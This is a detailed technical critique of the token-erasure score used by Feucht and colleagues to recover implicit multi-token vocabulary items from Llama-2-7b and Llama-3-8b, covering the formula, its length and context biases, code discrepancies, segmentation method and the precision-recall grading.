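$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}(t+i) - P_i^{(9)}(t+i)$$

If the previous-token probe at "Wars" gives "Star" a probability of 0.9 at layer 1 and 0.2 at layer 9 (invented figures), then δ is 0.7. A negative δ means that the token was easier for the probe to read at layer 9 than at layer 1.

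Feucht and colleagues chose layer 9 because of how the curves behaved in both models. Layer 1 is a sensible starting point because a hidden state can't lose information about earlier tokens until attention has added it, and the embedding comes before any attention.

Because δ is a difference between probabilities, it can't be larger than the probability at layer 1. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as 0.45, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.02 counts as only 0.18, even though it is a 90% drop. This puts words with rare pieces at a disadvantage. The probes were trained on few examples of those pieces and may give them a low probability at layer 1, which leaves little room for a drop.

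The two probabilities also come from different probes, so if the layer-9 probe is less confident overall, δ will be positive at ordinary tokens too. δ doesn't include the layers in between, so a token that becomes more readable up to layer 4 and then returns to its earlier level has a δ of zero.

### From single drops to a score

The score for a span of $n$ tokens from position $a$ to position $b$ begins with $\delta(b,0)$, the drop for the last token when the probe reads it from its own hidden state. Feucht and colleagues include this term because the hidden state at the last token of a word or name loses information about that token as well as the tokens before it.

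The score then includes the drops at offsets −1 and −2 for every token in the span. A drop raises the score if the earlier token is inside the span and lowers it if the earlier token comes before the span. The subtraction is based on the finding that the previous token does not become harder to read at the first token of a name. If it does become harder to read at the first token of a span, the span has probably started too late. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the span `g`, `ary`, which should score lower for leaving out `_Cal` if `_Cal` becomes harder to read at `g`.

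Finally, they divide by $1+2n$, the number of δ values in the sum, so that they can compare spans of different lengths. The full formula is

$$\psi_{a,b} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(b,0) + \sum_{t=a}^{b}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

where $s(t,i)$ is −1 if $t+i < a$ and 1 otherwise. The score is therefore an average of drops, some of them with their signs reversed, and it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The project page gives a range of 0.0 to 1.0, but the sample output in Feucht's code includes scores as low as −0.335.

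### A worked example

The following values for the text "go to Calgary" are invented. In the last three columns, a plus or minus sign shows whether each drop is added or subtracted when scoring that span, and a dash means the drop is not used.

| Token and where the probe reads it | δ | Cal, g, ary | g, ary | to, Cal, g, ary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary, at ary | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| g, at ary | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
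| Cal, at ary | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cal, at g | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| to, at g | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| to, at Cal | −0.1 | +0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| go, at Cal | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| go, at to | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| The token before go, at to | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **Sum** | | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| **Number of terms** | | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| **ψ** | | **0.36** | **0.08** | **0.23** |

The complete name scores highest. Leaving out `Cal` turns two large drops into penalties. Adding "to" lowers the score less because the readability of "to" hardly changed, but its slight increase now counts against the span and the divisor grows by two.

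A span can also end too early. The score of `Cal`, `g` depends on $\delta(g,0)$, which the table doesn't include because none of its spans end in `g`. Even if that drop were 1, the largest possible, the span would score only 1.7/5, or 0.34. The longer span `go`, `to`, `Cal`, `g`, which Feucht and colleagues give as an example of a bad span, would score at most 0.14 if the readability of the tokens before `go` did not change.

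On its own, `ary` scores (0.6 − 0.7 − 0.5)/3, or −0.20. The end of a word should often score below zero when it stands alone, because the preceding tokens that were erased lie outside the span. In the sample output about Thelonious Monk, the two lowest scores shown are −0.335 for "itions", the end of "compositions", and −0.231 for "ations", the end of "improvisations". For "itions", the drops for the two preceding tokens must add up to about 1.0 more than the drop for "itions" itself. Strong erasure can therefore produce a very low score if the span starts too late in the word.

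### How length affects the score

When a span has two or more tokens, exactly three of its terms concern tokens before it. The first token of the span looks back at two of them and the second token at one. That leaves $2n-2$ terms inside the span. If the earlier tokens stay equally readable, the three outside terms are zero, and the highest possible score is

$$\psi_{\max} = \frac{2n-2}{2n+1}$$

This ceiling follows from the formula alone. A span could reach it only if the probes assigned every token inside it probability 1 at layer 1 and probability 0 at layer 9. A single token has one inside term and two outside terms, so its ceiling is 1/3.

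The next table compares the ceiling with the score of a span in which the last token shows perfect erasure and the other tokens show none. In both columns, the tokens before the span stay equally readable.

| Tokens in the span | Ceiling | Perfect erasure at the last token only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The second column matters because the probing tests found erasure mainly at last tokens. Only three terms describe the last token of a longer span, and the rest describe the tokens before it. An eight-token name that followed the reported pattern exactly would get a low score, because a high score also requires drops at the middle tokens. The score therefore measures something slightly different from the probing tests, since it rewards any span whose tokens lose information about one another.

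Ordinary text can benefit from this, because ψ makes no allowance for the gradual decline in readability that affects all tokens in Llama-2-7b. Suppose that in a stretch of text without any lexical items, the current token's drop is always $c$ and the drop at offsets −1 and −2 is always $d$. For two or more tokens, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{c + (2n-6)\,d}{2n+1}$$

When $c$ and $d$ are both 0.2, spans that differ only in length score −0.04 at two tokens, 0.03 at three, 0.13 at eight and 0.17 at twenty. The three penalties affect the score less as the span gets longer, so the score approaches $d$.

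Long spans of ordinary text would therefore score higher than short ones, although a well-erased word should still score higher than both. One could remove this advantage by subtracting the average drop for each offset, measured on ordinary tokens, before calculating ψ. In this example, all the scores would then be zero.

### The influence of the tokens before a span

Published scores often exceed the ceiling, which is possible only if the tokens before the span became easier to read. In the Monk sentence, the highest-scoring span is "dramatic", with 0.582, although its two tokens, `dram` and `atic`, give it a ceiling of 0.40. The score is the average of five terms, so the terms sum to 2.91. The two terms inside the word can add at most 2, so the three outside it must add at least 0.91. This means the probabilities of the earlier tokens rose by at least 0.30 on average.

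The sentence reads "abrupt, dramatic use", so the two tokens before "dramatic" are `rupt`, the end of "abrupt", and a comma. The comma counts twice because the probes read it from both `dram` and `atic`. If the drops inside the word were 0.8 each instead of 1, which is still high, the average rise would have to be 0.44. Much of the score for "dramatic" therefore comes from these two tokens outside the word.

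Half of the 50 highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia also exceed their ceilings, going by the token counts that Feucht and colleagues print beside their results. The list gives "the Park" three tokens, so the counts may be one too high, perhaps because they include the start-of-text token. Correcting that would lower the ceilings and put more sequences above them.

The tokens before a word influence its score most when the word is short. In a two-token word, three of the five terms concern these preceding tokens and can move the score by up to 0.60 in either direction. In an eight-token span, they can move it by at most 0.18. The same word can also score differently after different words, even if its own tokens lose the same amount of information.

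Giving credit when earlier tokens become more readable could help to show where a name begins, because such rises sometimes occurred at the first token of a name. But a rise does not always come at a boundary. In the sample output, "cuss", the middle of "percussive" in the phrase "highly percussive attack", scores 0.398 by itself. That is above the single-token ceiling of 0.33, so "highly" or `per` must have become easier to read at that point. If it was `per`, the formula rewarded a boundary in the middle of a word. "Stride", a complete word in the same sentence, scores only 0.234.

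"Fifth" (0.384) and "using" (0.357) also exceed the ceiling as single tokens. Each is already a whole word, so its high score can't be a sign that the model joined several tokens together.

A simple check would be to report the inside and outside parts of ψ separately. The score could also count only drops for earlier tokens, not rises. It would still penalize a span that started too late, but no two-token word could exceed 0.40, and a high score for "dramatic" would have to come from erasure within the word itself.

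### Where the code departs from the formula

The formula requires every token to have two predecessors, which is not true at the start of a document. Feucht's code drops the missing terms and divides by the number that remain. The first real token follows the start-of-text token, so it lacks only the term for offset −2.

One span in the Monk sentence is "Monk'", made up of `Mon`, `k` and the apostrophe. One term is missing from its sum, so the code divides by six instead of seven, which gives a score of 0.321. If the missing term counted as zero and the divisor stayed at seven, the score would be 0.28.

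Dropping terms also raises the maximum possible score. For a span that begins at the first real token, the maximum is 0.50 with two tokens and 0.67 with three. For a span that includes the start-of-text token, the maximum is 1, because nothing comes before it and no penalties apply. Some of the high scores in the published lists could come from such positions, but this can't explain the score for "dramatic", which is near the end of its sentence.

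The script for single documents, `segment.py`, accepts other choices of layer but always loads the probes for layers 1 and 9, so any other choice would apply those probes to hidden states they were not trained on. The script for whole collections, `readout.py`, loads the probes that match the chosen layers.

The code also contains a line for including offset −3, which Feucht left switched off. Switching it on has no effect by itself, because neither script loads the probes for that offset and the scoring function skips missing values without warning.

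### What the score leaves out

The score leaves out offset −3, so it misses part of the erasure in words of four or more tokens. In "northeastern" (`_n`, `ort`, `he`, `astern`), a drop for `_n` raises the score at `ort` and `he` but doesn't count at `astern`. Yet in the probing tests, which included offset −3, the effect was clearest at the last token.

Adding the third offset would give a span of three or more tokens six outside terms instead of three, out of $3n+1$ in all. The ceiling would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 for three tokens and from 0.82 to 0.76 for eight. The scores of short words would depend even more on the text before them.

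The score also ignores how well the probes can read the other tokens of a span from their own hidden states. If `g` became unreadable at its own position in "Calgary", the score of the full name would not change. The formula uses only part of the contrast between last and middle tokens, because it raises the score when the last token is unreadable at its own position but not when the earlier tokens stay readable at theirs.

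More importantly, ψ doesn't depend on what follows the span, so "New York" gets the same score whether the text continues with "Times" or a full stop. The formula penalizes a span that starts too late, but one that ends too early only misses the drops at the tokens it leaves out. This may let through fragments such as "liquid cry", presumably from "liquid crystal", which has a score of 0.553 in the published results for Llama-2-7b.

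The code already calculates δ for every token in the document, so the drops that would expose such a fragment are available. One could add three penalties at the end of a span to match the three at the start. They would cover the drops of the span's tokens at the next two positions, again using offsets −1 and −2. In the invented example, suppose that $\delta(g,0)$ is 0.2 and that `g` stays equally readable at the token after "Calgary". Without the extra penalties, `Cal`, `g` scores 0.9/5, or 0.18. With them, the large drops at `ary` would count against it, lowering its score to −0.3/8, or about −0.04.

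## Reading out a vocabulary from documents

Each erasure score applies to one span, but a document contains thousands of overlapping spans. Feucht and colleagues use the scores to divide each document into spans that don't overlap. They then collect the multi-token spans from many documents into a list.

### From scores to a list

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Cut the document to its first 256 tokens, including the start-of-text token.
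2. Score every span, from single tokens up to the whole text. With 256 tokens there are 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 spans.
3. Sort the spans by score and accept the highest.
4. Go down the sorted list and accept each span that doesn't overlap one already accepted, until the accepted spans cover the text.
5. Discard the single tokens.
6. Pool the remaining spans from all documents by their text and average the scores for each.
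7. Keep the sequences that occur more than once and rank them by average score.

Step 4 always covers the whole text, because every token is also a span. The printed version of the algorithm has a redundant loop that scores a span of $m$ tokens $m$ times, which would take about 2.8 million calculations for 256 tokens. Feucht's code scores each span once and gets the same result.

The released script stops after step 6. It saves the counts and averages, but it doesn't remove sequences that occur only once or sort the rest. It prints the first 51 entries, in the order it found them, under the heading "Top 50 Vocabulary Entries". Anyone who wants to reproduce the published ranking has to add the last step.

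Because each article is cut at 256 tokens, 500 articles supply at most 128,000 tokens, about half the size of the Wikipedia sample used to test the probes. The list also has no minimum score, so a multi-token span can enter it with a score near zero or negative, provided the span occurs twice. Both occurrences can be in the same document, so a surname repeated in one article can qualify.

The averages are biased upwards because the script averages only the occurrences it accepted as spans. Suppose a word scores 0.6 in two places and −0.1 in eight others, where the algorithm doesn't accept it as a span. Its published average would be 0.6, but the average over all ten occurrences would be 0.04.

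### Why the best span can spoil the division

Accepting the highest-scoring span first is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never reconsiders. It need not give the highest total score for the document. Suppose a text has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with these invented scores:

| Span | Score |
|---|---|
| B C | 0.50 |
| A B | 0.45 |
| C D | 0.45 |
| A alone, D alone | −0.10 each |
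| B alone, C alone | 0 each |
| Any longer span | 0.10 |

The greedy method accepts B C, which rules out A B and C D. It must then accept A and D as single tokens, for a total of 0.30. Dividing the text into A B and C D would give 0.90.

Dynamic programming would find the better division. It works out the best total for the first token, then for the first two, and so on, reusing the earlier results. If $T(k)$ is the best total for the first $k$ tokens and $T(0)=0$, then

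$$T(k) = \max_{1 \le j \le k}\bigl[T(j-1) + \psi_{j,k}\bigr]$$

where $j$ is the first token of the last span. In the example, $T(2)$ is 0.45, from the span A B. For $T(4)$, the options include $T(3)$ plus D, which is 0.35, and $T(2)$ plus C D, which is 0.90. Jackson, Scargle and colleagues (2003), in *An Algorithm for Optimal Partitioning of Data on an Interval*, proved that this method finds the best division for any score that adds up over segments. A text of 256 tokens has $2^{255}$ possible divisions, but the method needs only the same 32,896 span scores. Feucht's code stores those scores in a matrix named `dp`, the usual abbreviation for dynamic programming, but then chooses spans greedily.

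Jackson and colleagues developed their algorithm because earlier greedy methods often gave divisions far from optimal. Those methods split or merged segments step by step, so their results don't show how much the greedy choice worsens the division here.

Adding up ψ would tend to favour many short spans, because ψ is an average and each extra span adds another average to the total. If two tokens score 0.25 each alone and 0.40 together, keeping them apart gives the higher total, 0.50. Jackson and colleagues warn that some scores lead to one segment per data point, and they suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each segment. With a penalty of 0.20, the two tokens would score 0.20 together and 0.10 apart. Multiplying each span's score by its number of tokens would also give the pair a higher score together than apart.

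The greedy method does have one advantage for compiling a list, since it always keeps the highest-scoring span in each document. Dynamic programming might break up that span to improve the total score, as it does with B C.

### The Thelonious Monk passage

The main published example is a Wikipedia sentence about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, which Feucht's code divides using Llama-2-7b. The table combines scores from the paper and the notes on the code.

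| Accepted span | Score | Place in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| dramatic | 0.582 | Whole word |
| twists | 0.555 | Whole word |
| low bass | 0.415 | Part of "low bass notes" |
| cuss | 0.398 | Middle of "percussive" |
| fifth | 0.384 | Start of "fifths" |
| flat ninths, | 0.339 | Phrase with its comma |
| Monk' | 0.321 | "Monk's" without the "s" |
| stride | 0.315 | Whole word |
| melodic | 0.234 | Whole word |
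| silences | 0.203 | Whole word |
| s, | 0.183 | End of "fifths," |
| together, | 0.028 | Word with its comma |
| , and fast whole | 0.016 | Part of "and fast whole tone runs" |
| ive | −0.080 | End of "percussive" |
| s | −0.140 | End of "Monk's" |
| ations | −0.231 | End of "improvisations" |
| itions | −0.335 | End of "compositions" |

Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that many multi-token words don't score highly, but they consider the top spans plausible lexical items. The sentence has fifteen words that the tokenizer splits, counting "Monk's". The method recovers five exactly: "dramatic", "twists", "stride", "melodic" and "silences". It puts "ninths" inside a longer span, cuts "Monk's" short and leaves the other eight split.

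The negative scores at the bottom belong to pieces of words that the method failed to join. The full division on the project page shows `compos` and `itions` as separate spans. `compos` must have scored at least as high as "compositions", because otherwise the algorithm would have reached the whole word first, and nothing else in the final division would have blocked it. Once the algorithm had accepted `compos`, `itions` had to be a separate span.

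Dynamic programming might have joined the two pieces of "compositions". The score of `compos` isn't among the six highest in the sentence, so it is at most 0.357, and the two pieces together contribute at most about 0.02 to the total. Joining them would have raised the total if "compositions" scored higher than their combined contribution.

Accepting single tokens can also prevent the method from finding words, even though it later discards those tokens. It accepted `cuss` with a score of 0.398, which ruled out "percussive" as a span. It also accepted "fifth", which ruled out "fifths" and left "s," as a multi-token span. A second "s," elsewhere would have been enough to put that fragment in the vocabulary. Placing multi-token spans with positive scores first, then filling the gaps with single tokens, could avoid this, but it would also make weak spans such as "together," more likely to be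 accepted.

### What the published lists contain

Feucht and colleagues ran the method on 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 documents from the Pile, and published the 50 highest-ranked sequences for each model and dataset.

| Model and text | Sequences found | Highest score | 50th score | Top 50 with exactly two occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, Wikipedia | 1,808 | 0.685 | 0.546 | 38 |
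| Llama-2-7b, Pile | 1,658 | 0.736 | 0.530 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8b, Wikipedia | 892 | 0.573 | 0.424 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8b, Pile | 819 | 0.628 | 0.460 | 31 |

Most of the top entries therefore have averages based on only two scores. Averages of two scores vary more than averages of ten, so rare sequences are more likely to reach either end of the ranking by chance. In the Llama-2-7b Wikipedia list, "North Dakota" averages 0.601 over ten occurrences, so its score is better supported than that of "Gottsche", which ranks first with 0.685 over two. Requiring five occurrences would make the ranking more reliable but leave only three of these 50 entries: "North Dakota", "Gators" and "Bogue".

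The Llama-2-7b lists consist mostly of words and names. The Wikipedia list includes "intermittently" (0.613), "Mediterranean" (0.568) and "Czech Republic" (0.547), and the Pile list includes "excursion", "peptides" and "wild type". The lists also include fragments, such as "enn State" from "Penn State" and "Eurocop", presumably from "Eurocopter". The fourth-highest entry in the Pile list is a row of 72 equals signs.

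Some entries are hard to judge because the lists give no context. "Borough" might be the English word or the end of a place name. The script pools spans by their text alone, so one entry could combine both uses.

Llama-3-8b's Wikipedia list also has good entries, such as "Royal Navy" (0.446), "Swahili" (0.539) and "São Paulo" (0.471). But it contains far more phrases than Llama-2-7b's list. Of its top 50 entries, 29 contain a space, compared with eight for Llama-2-7b. Many are stock wording from Wikipedia, such as "may refer to:", "its population was" and "External links", which occurs 69 times. Others begin or end inside a word or name, including "an unincorpor", "Elisio de Med" and "ate women's football".

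In the Pile list for Llama-3-8b, 34 of the top 50 entries are code, markup, formulas or strings of digits and symbols. One is the database command `INSERT INTO` with the punctuation and line break before it. The remaining entries include "reticulum", "trachea" and "thank you for your understanding". Feucht and colleagues see some of the phrases and LaTeX commands as interesting cases of larger units. They also stress that the results depend heavily on the documents. Running the method on legal contracts, for example, would probably produce a list full of stock legal phrases, whether or not the model treats them differently from other common phrases.

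### The token counts look wrong

The published lists give each sequence a token count, $n$, that is usually one higher than expected. "External links" has a count of three and "world around us" has a count of four. The clearest cases are "HP" and "MG", which have two characters each but a count of three.

The cause is unclear, because the released script doesn't calculate these counts. The start-of-text token that the script keeps in each document is unlikely to explain them, since only a span at the very beginning could include it, and "External links" is normally a heading near the end of an article. Perhaps someone tokenized the finished entries again without removing the start-of-text token that the Llama tokenizers add to any text, which would add one to every count. Elsewhere in the code, Feucht removes this token before counting the tokens in a word.

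This would also explain the entries with a count of two, such as "storm" and "fiction". The method should discard entries that are only one token long, but "fiction" might take two tokens inside "non-fiction" and only one by itself, and the extra marker would raise that count to two.

The counts for Llama-3-8b may have a second error. "11-117" has six characters and a count of seven, which suggests that each digit counted as a separate token. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer does separate digits, but Llama-3-8b's joins up to three digits into one token, so the sequence should take only three tokens. "INSURANCE" also has a count of five in both models' lists, though their tokenizers differ. Whoever made the lists may have used Llama-2-7b's tokenizer for both models.

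These errors wouldn't change the scores, which come from the original tokens, but they affect how to interpret the scores. If the printed counts for Llama-2-7b are one too high, except where the count is two, then 43 of its top 50 Wikipedia entries exceed their ceilings, compared with 25 if the counts are correct. Nearly all of the highest scores would then depend partly on tokens outside the sequence.

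### Why Llama-3's entries are longer

Feucht and colleagues attribute the longer entries to Llama-3-8b's larger list of tokens. Because the model has fewer words to assemble from several tokens, its implicit vocabulary might consist more of phrases and pieces of code. This could also explain why the Llama-3-8b lists are shorter, since fewer words are left to find and a long phrase is less likely to occur twice than a short word. The lists are shorter even though 256 of Llama-3-8b's tokens usually cover more text than 256 of Llama-2-7b's.

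The two models' divisions of the same documents illustrate the contrast. In the article about the swimmer Sweetapple, the highest-scoring span for Llama-2-7b is "Australian Institute" (0.579). For Llama-3-8b, it is "After the Games she commented", together with the full stop before it and the quotation mark after it (0.443). In a programming question from the Pile, the highest-scoring span is "submodel" (0.559) for Llama-2-7b and "re really brave:" (0.634), from "if you're really brave:", for Llama-3-8b.

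A larger list of tokens can explain why there are fewer split words to find, but not why a model would treat "After the Games she commented" as a unit. The phrase's meaning follows from its words, and its span begins with the end of the previous sentence. The project page has better candidates from the programming question, ["tl;dr" and "ugly workaround"], which Feucht and colleagues describe as common internet language.

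The score may be part of the reason, since the general decline in readability favours long spans of ordinary text over short ones. These long spans face less competition when a document has few split words with strong erasure. The code does not limit span length, although it contains a disabled condition that would have restricted spans to six tokens.

A mild general decline wouldn't explain the Sweetapple span, though. If the span has seven tokens and the tokens before it stayed equally readable, the probes' probabilities inside it must have fallen by about 0.55 on average. If every token in the article behaved alike, the average fall must have been about 0.74. Either Llama-3-8b's probes lose a lot of probability on ordinary text or something about this phrase is unusual.

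The published curves aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they show accuracy, not probabilities. A better test would be to subtract the average drop at ordinary tokens, as suggested above, and rerun the method. If phrases such as "its population was" then ranked lower while "Swahili" and "Royal Navy" stayed near the top, the length effect would be the better explanation. If the phrases kept their ranks, it would be more likely that Llama-3-8b processes them differently from ordinary text.

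## Grading the recovered vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues graded their lists by precision and recall, two standard measures that compare a set of findings with a reference set. Precision is the share of the recovered sequences that belong to the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the method recovered:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M}{R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M}{S}$$

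Here $R$ is the number of sequences recovered, $S$ is the size of the reference set and $M$ is the number of matches between them. If a method returns ten sequences and three of them match items in a reference set of 60, its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 0.05.

Nobody has a list of the items that a model treats as units, so "Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs" uses two substitutes. One is every multi-token word found by splitting the documents at white space, and the other is every name that spaCy found.

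| Model and text | Words: precision | Words: recall | Names: precision | Names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, Wikipedia | 0.306 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.016 |
| Llama-2-7b, Pile | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3-8b, Wikipedia | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3-8b, Pile | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

For Llama-2-7b, words and names together make up 44.9 per cent of the sequences recovered from Wikipedia and 29.68 per cent of those from the Pile. For Llama-3-8b, the shares are only 5 and 3 per cent.

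The two combined figures for Llama-2-7b don't seem to have been calculated the same way. The Wikipedia figure is exactly the sum of 30.6 and 14.3, which is correct only if no entry counts as both a word and a name, but "Mediterranean" and "Kuwait" would normally count as both. The same sum for the Pile is 37.6, but the reported figure is 29.68, almost the same as the figure for words alone. Depending on the overlap, the true share could be anywhere from 30.6 to 44.9 per cent on Wikipedia and from 29.6 to 37.6 per cent on the Pile. The two datasets may therefore differ much less than the combined figures suggest.

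All these figures treat the list as an unordered set, although ψ is supposed to rank it. The top of the list is better than the rest. Judging by the text alone, nearly 40 of the 50 highest-scoring Wikipedia entries for Llama-2-7b are complete words or names. For Llama-3-8b, about a quarter of the top 50 are, compared with 5 per cent of the whole list. Precision at several cut-offs, such as the top 50 and the top 200, would show ψ performing better than the published averages do.

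### What limits recall

A sequence must occur at least twice to enter the list. This rule excludes about half of the distinct words in a text, because by Zipf's law a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the word of rank $r$ occurs about $C/r$ times, words down to rank $C$ occur at least once, but only those down to rank $C/2$ occur at least twice. The excluded share is probably higher for multi-token words, because tokenizers keep the most common words whole.

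The rule is strict because the method must also accept the word as a span both times. In the Monk sentence, the method recovered five of the fifteen split words. If it had a one-in-three chance of recovering a word at each occurrence, a word that occurred twice would enter the list only one time in nine. The method also processes only the first 256 tokens of each article, which leaves out about half of the Wikipedia sample.

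Even together, these limits don't seem to account for a recall of 0.016. With a one-in-three chance per occurrence, half the text unread and word frequencies that follow Zipf's law, recall for distinct words would be about 0.13. It would still be about 0.06 if no multi-token word occurred more than ten times.

Part of the gap may come from how the reference set was counted. A precision of 0.306 on 1,808 sequences means about 553 matches, and a recall of 0.016 then implies a reference set of about 35,000 words. That is a lot of distinct multi-token words for a sample of 256,000 tokens, so the set may include every occurrence of each word. A word that occurs ten times would then add ten to the reference set but at most one to the matches, and even a perfect list would have a recall far below 1. This would fit the suspiciously high total of 80,606 from the probing tests. If that total is the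 number of tokens in all multi-token words, the 35,000 occurrences would average 2.3 tokens each.

The effect of the two-occurrence rule would be easy to measure, because the released script also saves sequences that occur only once. Including these sequences would raise recall but might lower precision, since an accidental fragment is less likely than a real word to occur twice.

### Why "gold medalists" counts as an error

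The Llama-3-8b list includes "gold medalists", which counts as an error under both standards. Splitting at white space cannot produce a phrase that contains a space, and spaCy labels names rather than ordinary nouns. "Thank you for your understanding" and every LaTeX command with a space in it also count as errors under both. Llama-3-8b's list consists largely of phrases and code, so its precision was bound to be low whether or not the model treats those sequences as units.

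White space is a poor guide to units of meaning. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) cite expressions such as "by the way" and languages such as Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. They also note that German has a single word for "spacesuit helmet", "Raumanzughelm". Grading against space-separated words would credit a method for recovering the German word but penalize it for recovering the English phrase.

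"Gold medalists" probably isn't a lexical item by the definition Feucht and colleagues adopted, because its meaning follows from its two words. The reference sets can't show whether it is one.

Some fragments may deserve more credit as well. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write out pieces of words from their hidden states, as Kaplan and colleagues had tested for whole words. They split "Layla" into `L`, `ay` and `la`. The model could produce "Lay" from the state at `ay` after the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at `la` after the fifth. They found this step-by-step merging from the start of a word in several languages. "Eurocop" and "dehydrogen" could therefore be units that a model forms on the way to a longer word. This would not apply to "enn State", which starts in the middle of a word.

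### The choice of end layer

Feucht and colleagues repeated the grading on Wikipedia text for Llama-2-7b with four other end layers in place of layer 9. Recall was the same for words and names at every end layer.

| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for words | 0.307 | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.330 | 0.319 |
| Precision for names | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
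| Recall for either | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The conference version of the paper says that recall seems best at layer 9 and that precision improves by a few points in later layers. The preprint repeats this in a caption, but its main text calls the other end layers after the drop "roughly equivalent" to layer 9. That description is fair for precision, but recall at layer 9 is more than five times as high as at any later layer.

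The recall figures are odd. Precision was similar but recall was much lower, so if the reference set stayed the same, the other end layers produced only about 200 to 350 sequences, instead of 1,808. The method divides every document completely into spans whichever end layer is used, so it is hard to see why layers 5 and 13 would both yield so few repeated sequences. The runs for those layers may have used fewer documents, though neither version reports this.

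The gain in precision could also be chance, because the lists are so short. At 300 sequences, a precision of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.027, which is larger than the gain over 0.306.

The ablation therefore supports only the conclusion that precision depends little on the end layer. It is weak evidence that layer 9 is best, especially as it includes no other layer between 5 and 13. According to the notes on Feucht's code, the probing tests and the published Wikipedia lists used the same 500 articles, so the layer was not chosen independently of the text used for grading. Running layers 7 to 11 on 500 new articles would show whether the peak in recall is real.

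### No independent list to check against

The central objection to the grading is that it measures agreement with English spelling and with spaCy, while the aim was to find the model's own units. A program that split text at white space and kept the multi-token words would have perfect precision and recall for words by construction, but it would reveal nothing about the model beyond its tokenizer.

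Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no authoritative reference" to separate a true unit with a high ψ from a mistake in their method. They argue that a good method should find many multi-token words and names because these are likely lexical items, though these two sets surely don't cover every case in which a model groups tokens. On their project page, they concede that recall is low but say that the score "seems to precisely mark" plausible items in the Monk passage.

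The erasure score uses no information about spaces or names beyond what the tokens carry, so a match is some evidence that erasure coincides with real words. But the substitutes for the model's true vocabulary leave out phrases and include words that may not be in it. Llama-2-7b could not write out some multi-token words from their last tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a hint that its inner lexicon doesn't cover all words. The published precision could therefore be higher or lower than the share of entries that are real units for the model.

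### Checks that would say more

Feucht and colleagues reported the comparison with words and names and the ablation of the end layer. They did not report a chance level, a baseline from word statistics or any comparison with another measure of what the model treats as a unit.

To estimate chance precision, one could keep the span lengths in each document but shuffle their order, so that the boundaries move, then apply the same two-occurrence rule and grade the result. If the Wikipedia sample contains about 35,000 occurrences of multi-token words, a randomly placed two-token span would be one of them at most 14 per cent of the time. So the 30.6 per cent for Llama-2-7b is probably better than chance, but the 4.4 per cent for Llama-3-8b may not be. This test would also help to interpret the ablation. If shuffled spans also had a precision near 0.3, precision would be flat across end layers because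 it had little to do with erasure.

Plain word statistics are a more demanding baseline. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two tokens occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If `x` occurs 10 times in 100,000 tokens, `y` 20 times and the pair 8 times, the pair is 4,000 times as common as chance predicts, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about 12. If "of" occurs 3,000 times in the same text, "the" 6,000 times and "of the" 900 times, the PMI is only 2.3. For longer spans, one could use the lowest PMI at any point inside the span. PMI exaggerates the importance of very rare pairs, so PMI and the erasure score ψ should use the same minimum count. If PMI recovered as many words and names as ψ from the same 500 articles, the published grades would not be evidence that the probes had found anything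 specific to the model.

Comparing a sequence's ψ scores across documents would show whether they depend on the sequence itself or on its context. One could divide the articles into two halves and correlate the scores of sequences that occur in both, using every occurrence, including those the method didn't accept as spans. The occurrences should follow different words, because the preceding tokens also affect the score. Otherwise, a sequence such as "External links" might score consistently just because it always appears in much the same place.

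Whole-word decoding can be compared with ψ without relying on spelling conventions. If ψ reflects a model's own vocabulary, it should be higher for words the model can write out from the last token than for words it can't. Kaplan and colleagues found that most decodable words appear after three to five layers, which is within the range where ψ measures erasure. No one appears to have compared the two measures word by word.

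Busigin and Pinter developed another possible way to grade recovered vocabulary. They ranked artificially split words by how closely the final state matched that of the whole word, then computed the difference between the average layer-2 hidden states of the top and bottom fifths. They scored other words by how far their states pointed along this direction. In Llama-2-7b, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94 per cent of the time for isolated words and 97 per cent for words in sentences. Shuffling the labels, a kind of control that ψ lacks, lowered the figure to between 49 and 52 per cent.

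A direction learned from isolated words also worked on new words in Wikipedia sentences, reaching 91 per cent. All these tests leave out the middle three-fifths, which makes them easier. Still, one could apply the direction to the last token of each sequence on the erasure list. The main uncertainty is whether it works for words that have no single-token form, because Busigin and Pinter had no standard for testing this. A causal test could avoid the need for such a standard by disrupting early attention within a span and measuring the damage to answers that depend on the span's meaning. The damage should be greater for sequences with a high ψ than for equally common sequences with a low ψ.

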